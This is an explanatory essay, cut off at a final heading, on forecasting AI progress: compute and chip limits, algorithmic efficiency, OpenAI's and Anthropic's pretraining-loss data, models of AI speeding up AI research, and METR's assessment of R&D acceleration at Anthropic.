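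According to 80,000 Hours, the world's total AI compute has grown about threefold a year, because spending on AI chips has roughly doubled each year and the chips have become about 1.6 times as efficient. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, about fourfold a year, because companies have given them a bigger share of the chips. Lengthening a run also increases its compute, since using the same chips for six months instead of three doubles the amount. But a company can't give a run more than all its chips, and a run lasting several years would finish with outdated methods. So even without shortages, growth in the largest runs should eventually slow to about threefold a year.

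A similar limit applies to reinforcement learning, the training that produced reasoning models. It used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. It now takes up most of the total and can grow only as fast as the total does. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave this as a reason to expect METR's trend to return towards its older, slower rate. That hadn't happened by November 2026, when time horizons were still doubling in less than four months.

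### Chips and electricity

Chip production is probably the hardest limit to get around. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phone chips, so the supply of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up about half of TSMC's advanced capacity. After one more doubling, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

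Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, chip production might be able to grow by only about 20% a year from 2029 onward. If each chip also became 30% better every year, compute would grow each year by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.5. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, so a memory shortage could limit supply even if TSMC had spare capacity.

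Electricity is a less strict limit than the supply of chipmaking machines. Even if chip sales stay at their current level, AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028. Forecasts for that year range from 3.5% to 8.4%. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise the share to at least 40%. Building enough power stations for that would take years and could run into planning rules and a shortage of skilled workers. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, whereas they couldn't get a second ASML within a few years at any price.

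### Whether AI can pay for its own growth

The next stage of growth in computing power looks affordable. 80,000 Hours estimates that by about 2028 a company could train a model with around 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. The training run would cost about $6 billion, on a cluster of chips worth about $60 billion. The leading AI companies were together earning about $100 billion a year by September 2026, and large technology companies were already spending tens of billions on data centres of this kind.

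A further hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, an investment comparable to building the railways. Companies could afford that only if AI revenue kept growing extremely fast. Revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. At the 2026 pace, it would reach $1 trillion a year in about 16 months. If it tripled each year, it would take just over two years.

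Computing power might not grow to the level needed. If AI becomes superb at mathematics and programming but stays poor at long, vaguely defined projects, companies will eventually run out of suitable work to give it. Revenue would then level off. Cheaper models that anyone can download would also catch up and reduce the leading AI developers' profits, and investors would have less reason to pay for the next round of data centres.

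Extra money also takes time to increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a chip factory takes about three years to build, so a surge of revenue in 2028 would pay for factories that open in about 2031. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, so there is plenty of room to spend more, but the delay may make some slowdown around 2029 hard to avoid even if AI turns out to be enormously profitable.

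The pace of compute growth affects the shape of an AI timeline as well as its median. If compute grows fastest between now and about 2030, the chance of reaching a milestone in any given year should also be highest in that period. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI able to contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by about 2028 to 2032, its chance of arriving in each later year falls substantially. A forecaster who accepts this should put more probability on both the next few years and dates decades away, and less on the years in between.

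### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that an AI's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, so that growth in algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on the compute available for experiments, E. After a short adjustment period:

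growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of a company's compute, then algorithms and training compute slow down together. From 2019 to 2025 compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies a simple rule:

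future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

These growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the ratio of the new rate to the old would be log 1.5 ÷ log 4, or about 0.29. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every 14 months.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in ability should come from compute. Time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the top.

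The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections for future compute, under which growth slows from about 2028. As a result, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth. If the levelling-off in the test is real, delays get longer still, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

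Recent progress has made some of these dates obsolete. AI had reached roughly a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by November 2026, so a one-month horizon is only about two doublings away. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in early 2028, before most of the slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon at 80% reliability was about three hours in September 2026, which is nearly six doublings short of a work-month. Those doublings would take about two years at the fast pace but about three and a half at the old one, well into the period when chips may be scarce.

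The proportional rule has also failed once. Time horizons began growing much faster in 2024, when companies started using reinforcement learning heavily, but growth in total compute didn't speed up to match. Another new method could make time horizons grow faster even while compute growth slows.

The assumption most open to dispute is that compute, not labour, limits research. It rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, rather than 50%, but including millions of AI researchers might change the result a great deal.

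### How a slowdown changes the date

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best systems use. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level in log 1,000 ÷ log 12, or 2.8 years. The table compares this with the times for slower growth and for a milestone that needs a million times more effective compute.

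| Yearly growth | 1,000-fold gap | Million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Compute 1.5×, algorithms 3× | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Compute 1.5×, algorithms 1.5× | 8.5 years | 17.0 years |
| Fast growth for two years, then compute 1.5×, algorithms 3× | 3.3 years | 7.9 years |
| Fast growth for two years, then both 1.5× | 4.4 years | 12.9 years |

A slowdown that starts in two years barely delays a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, because effective compute will already have grown 144-fold by then. The same slowdown can more than double the wait for a milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute. People who agree completely about the limits on chips and power stations can therefore disagree about how much those limits matter, if they disagree about how close the milestone is.

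With a 1,000-fold gap, cutting compute growth from 4× to 1.5× a year adds 1.8 years. Then cutting algorithmic growth from 3× to 1.5× a year adds another 3.9 years, a longer delay because compute is already growing slowly. If algorithms depend on experiments as heavily as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a chip shortage would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

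## Better algorithms and training data

AI companies increase effective compute by buying chips and by improving their algorithms. Better network designs, training procedures and data get more out of each operation. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, which is a high share. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for 44% of the growth in effective compute (log 3 ÷ log 12). For algorithms to account for 60%, efficiency would have to grow eightfold a year. Forecasters disagree about the true rate, partly because they can't count improvements in algorithms the way they count chips.

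### Measuring a better algorithm

To compare two training methods, researchers find how much compute each needs to reach the same performance:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If an old method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 10²², the new method is 100 times as efficient. Benchmarks saturate too quickly to track performance over long periods, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) builds a single scale for comparing models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

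The usual measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with an example. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so 40% gives a loss of 0.92 and 50% gives 0.69. The pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over a whole text.

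The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which analysed hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. It also put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, which averages closer to 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this total might be ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute.

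Newer figures are mostly higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold gains a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year at AI companies. At a tenfold rate, algorithms' share would be 62%, within the essay's range.

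### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network that most current language models use, and replaced its modern components with older ones. The replaced components included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network during training) and the method of encoding word order. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference.

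The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from switching to Transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they couldn't easily test, such as better data and networks that use only some of their parts for each word. The total was about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 2024 estimate.

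Their next experiment explained most of this gap. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at a loss that very small training runs could reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. By extending the curves, they estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

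A change in how developers divided compute between model size and training text also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. This correction made little difference in small training runs, but by 2023 it improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

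All the changes together made training about 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels, a gain of about 11.7 doublings. The switch to Transformers and the correction to the 2020 advice account for about 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%.

The exact figures are uncertain. The fitted curves begin at 10¹⁶ operations and must be extended to about 10²² to get the 2023 figures, so a small error in the slope would change those figures a lot. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and the study doesn't cover inventions made after 2023. Still, the study is good evidence that the gain from a new algorithm can depend heavily on how much compute a company has.

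### Why the rate depends on the comparison

Suppose the advantage of a new method over an old one grows with the cube root of compute:

efficiency gain = constant × compute^(1/3)

If compute grows fourfold a year, the measured gain rises by 59% a year, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of Transformers that use the same algorithms but ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its growth rate is zero when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as that model. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for judging whether algorithms are still improving.

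This is a problem for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by a separate trend in algorithms, because part of the algorithmic trend may have come from the growth in compute. That part would shrink if training runs stopped growing. A chip shortage would then reduce the gains from existing algorithms and leave researchers with less compute for experiments. For the million-fold gap in the previous section, this favours the 17-year estimate, where algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, over the 9.2-year estimate, where it doesn't.

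The size of the correction depends on how companies measure their progress. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company could train a model using the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The two estimates differ modestly because compute grew only threefold between 2025 and 2026. The difference would be much larger in a comparison with an algorithm from 2012.

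The results also suggest that algorithmic progress is uneven. The Transformer, invented in 2017, accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured in doublings. A forecast for the next three years should allow for either small refinements alone or another invention as important as the Transformer. Such an invention could be hard to recognise, because it might look useless in a small experiment.

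### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Pretraining loss doesn't measure much of the recent progress, including the gains from reinforcement learning and from letting reasoning models think for longer. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and makes the kinds of steps that led to a correct answer more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. That equals about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

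*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses what loss does not measure. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and Hoffmann's team corrected his 2020 advice on model size. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of the figures from his article, including scores on a capability index called AECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
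|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

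Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best downloadable models. The leading companies' private models may differ, but for downloadable ones, a forecast based only on loss would miss about half the progress.

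Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in about April 2024, an acceleration that came with reasoning models. The exact cause is hard to isolate because companies increased reinforcement learning and thinking time in the same few months. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both accelerations, with Anthropic adopting it later. If so, they are poor evidence that progress will keep speeding up, because each company's progress sped up only once.

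### Text, synthetic data and training environments

The supply of text could limit pretraining. With compute growing fourfold a year, companies need about twice as much text every year, and people don't write that quickly. Companies can reuse text, but models eventually learn little from repetition, and training on lower-quality sources may make them worse.

Choosing better text can make training more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which one carefully filtered dataset made training ten times as efficient, though most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another. Raschka expects some future gains to come from fairly boring work on data, such as deciding how much computer code to include.

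Companies can also train models on synthetic data, which is text that AI models produce. This works best when the output is easy to check. For example, a program can test code or verify a proof, so developers can keep only the correct answers. Subtle errors in a history essay are much harder to filter out, and a model trained on the essay may repeat them.

Reinforcement learning needs training environments rather than passages of text. An environment contains a task, the tools for doing it and a way to score the result. For example, it might be a copy of a software project with a bug, plus tests that pass once the bug is gone. Developers can make huge numbers of these for programming and mathematics. An environment for managing a research group would be harder to build, because a good decision might take months to show results and experts might still disagree about whether it was good. This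 difficulty could delay a superhuman AI researcher much more than an automated coder.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes loss as key to understanding AI progress. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

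Most of the recent improvement was sudden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began falling quickly with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives a range of four to ten times as fast, depending on how METR fits the trend.

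This is surprising. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss, so steady growth in compute should reduce the loss by less each year. Either OpenAI's effective compute grew much faster in 2026 or the chart is misleading about the trend.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from 2025, which also fits this explanation. If so, the slow and fast periods belong to a single trend, whether or not AI did some of the research.

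Forecasts depend on which trend is used. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at three rates. The middle row assumes that the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4.

| Trend | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2025 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
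| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 1.4 years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | About 5 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is the most reasonable guide. Nobody knows whether a loss of 0.70 would be enough for a superhuman AI researcher, so none of these rows gives a date for that milestone.

### Doubts about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the test sample is small. The curve may also be distorted because OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the loss per piece can rise even when the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its progress before 2026 was better than it looks and the acceleration was smaller. But the change can't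 explain the rapid fall in loss since February unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

Testing only on code might also exaggerate progress, because companies have trained recent models on more code. Ivanov checked this by testing the downloadable models on code, web text and a mixture of other data. The choice of test data made little difference to his results, which makes this objection less worrying.

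Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some independent evidence. The two companies used different test data, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the losses. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This difference supports gw's explanation for part of OpenAI's acceleration, but a speed-up at Anthropic would need another cause.

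Kaplan also warns that companies can change their measured loss through choices about training or the format of the test. This matters most if governments or companies use loss to set limits on AI development, because developers would then have a reason to make their loss look higher than it is.

The acceleration also doesn't appear in two broader measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. In a note of 5 December that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly at this, and its recent ones mainly at prediction. The indexes could then have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Until there is better evidence, forecasters shouldn't treat a sevenfold faster fall in loss as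 sevenfold faster progress towards a milestone.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If the 2026 models fell on the same curve as the older ones, extra compute would explain the acceleration. If they did much better than that curve, the cause would be better algorithms or data. Davidson proposes that companies train models with their newest algorithms and last year's compute, to show how much of the gain remains without a bigger training run.

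OpenAI could test the catching-up explanation by publishing when it made each major improvement and when it first used each one in a large model. If most improvements date from 2024 and 2025, gw is probably right. Measuring loss per character on several kinds of text would avoid the problem with tokenisers and reduce the worry about a small code sample.

Even without new disclosures, OpenAI's next few models will help show whether its progress since February was mostly catching up. If that pace continues, its loss should reach 0.70 by about spring 2027. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, progress should slow before then, and its loss is more likely to reach 0.70 in 2028.

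## AI that speeds up AI research

Catching up may not explain all of the faster progress in 2026. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so each model may speed up the development of the next. This feedback loop could bring a milestone forward by years if it is strong enough; otherwise, chips and human researchers will continue to determine how fast AI improves.

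### From Good's argument to Davidson's model

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". But he didn't say how long each step would take. If each new design were much harder than the last, the machines could keep improving, but more and more slowly.

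Later writers filled this gap with assumptions about growth, which Thorstad reviews. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In one of his examples, AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The example depends on the difficulty staying low throughout.

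Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model made the process gradual. As the AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson used Cotra's method to estimate the training compute needed for AGI. He then divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute is needed to go from an AI that can do 20% of them to one that can do them all. In the model, total research effort depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute available to run it and the compute available for experiments. More effort produces better algorithms, which increase effective compute and so let AI do more of the tasks.

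AI starts speeding up research long before it can replace a researcher. With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model with the new data moves its median prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### When the loop accelerates

Models of this kind use an equation for how quickly algorithms improve:

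growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used these exponents to estimate the effect of a compute slowdown. Usually λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. If AI does all of it, R can grow along with A, because a company with algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

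growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, each time A doubles, so each doubling takes 0.87 (1 ÷ 1.15) times as long as the last. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took a year.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
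|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 20.2 years |

In the accelerating case, the tenth doubling takes less than four months, and the equation allows infinitely many doublings within eight years. Physical limits would stop the process well before then. In the slowing case, the tenth doubling takes three and a half years.

Even in the slowing case, AI could make a nearby milestone arrive much sooner. If AI suddenly made research effort ten times as large and λ were 0.4, algorithms would at first improve 2.5 times as fast (10^0.4). Three doublings would then take about 17 months, instead of the three years they would take at one a year. A forecaster who expects no intelligence explosion can still expect AI's help to bring a superhuman AI researcher much sooner.

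### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence, because the AI's intelligence would have to grow very fast for a long time.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. AI researchers might be better at fishing, but they would still run out of easy fish. Chalmers had supported his assumption by comparing the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

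Davidson replies by including the problem in his model. Research effort may still grow fast enough to compensate, so the dispute is about whether λ exceeds β.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that it probably does, though one of them has since put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at perhaps 40%. They cite estimates that doubling research effort has more than doubled software efficiency in four areas: image recognition, reinforcement learning, programs for solving logic problems, and linear programming (a method for finding the best way to allocate resources). The equation predicts this when λ is greater than β. However, these problems are much narrower than improving a general AI researcher, and the data on image recognition and reinforcement learning cover only ten and four years, respectively. The survey that collected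 the estimates also warns of serious flaws in how researchers made them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that the amount of AI labour grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. They argue that once the two are similar in size, total research effort would grow far faster than before. But the 25-fold figure combines growth in compute with growth in efficiency, and both could slow at once if AI stopped improving and investors lost interest.

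Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. If AI automates only a fifth of the work, even a thousandfold speed-up of that fifth makes the whole process 25% faster. This is a good reason to expect a modest effect while people still do important parts of the research. The objection is weaker for a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the parts that people do. The remaining bottleneck would mostly be compute for experiments.

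Physical limits matter more for hardware than for algorithms. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Better algorithms can run on chips that companies already own. Algorithms must also have limits, but nobody knows how close today's are to the best possible.

Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains, which Becker also cites. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This counts strongly against Chalmers's assumption. It also limits what we can conclude from the equation, because A measures efficiency, and a thousandfold rise in efficiency may bring a much smaller gain in ability.

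These objections are strongest against the prediction that AI will become vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad accepts that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Building a superhuman AI researcher may not require going further than that.

### Whether compute for experiments limits the loop

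AI researchers can propose thousands of new training methods, but they need chips to find out which ones work. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough formula for this:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). This limit can make the loop slow down instead of speeding up. If AI labour grows in proportion to A but experiment compute stays fixed, research effort grows only as A^0.55, and growth accelerates only if 0.55 × λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, 0.55 × λ is only 0.33, so each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time.

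One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a test model to a given level, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps less with methods that only show their value at large scale, as the Transformer largely did. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adds that companies with plenty of AI labour could move to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. AI might also learn to choose more informative experiments. Greenblatt's exponents are rough guesses, and nobody has data from a company with far more research labour than its chips can support.

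### Why faster coding is not equally faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would mean if the new code were as good as the old. Researchers also read, plan and interpret results, so the calculation uses a standard formula from economics:

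gain in a researcher's output = gain in code output^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). This result depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If the other work were a severe bottleneck, researchers would have moved time from coding to that work, and AI would have to speed up coding by much more than eightfold to explain the extra code. The time moved to other work would still make them more productive.

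By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make software progress only about 1.8 times as fast, because they have no more compute for experiments. Algorithms are also only part of the growth in effective compute. If they account for 44% of it, as in the earlier calculation, the eightfold increase in code makes total AI progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The gain in output may be smaller than 2.8-fold. AI often writes longer code than people do for the same purpose, and in an early-2025 METR experiment, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for this would reduce the gain to about twofold. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. But the gain could also be larger, because the calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding.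 Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold.

People's own estimates are less reliable. In the same METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

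A more direct measure is how much of the research AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But the company used its own models to rate the work, and people could still be making most of the important decisions if Claude leads 26% of tasks under human supervision.

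### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

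METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

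Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR hasn't determined which explanation is right, so 1.9 may be too high even for Anthropic.

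Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the latest unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump much less plausible.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

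Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who read the full version could disagree about AI's share.

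Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

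### How much AI must be helping researchers

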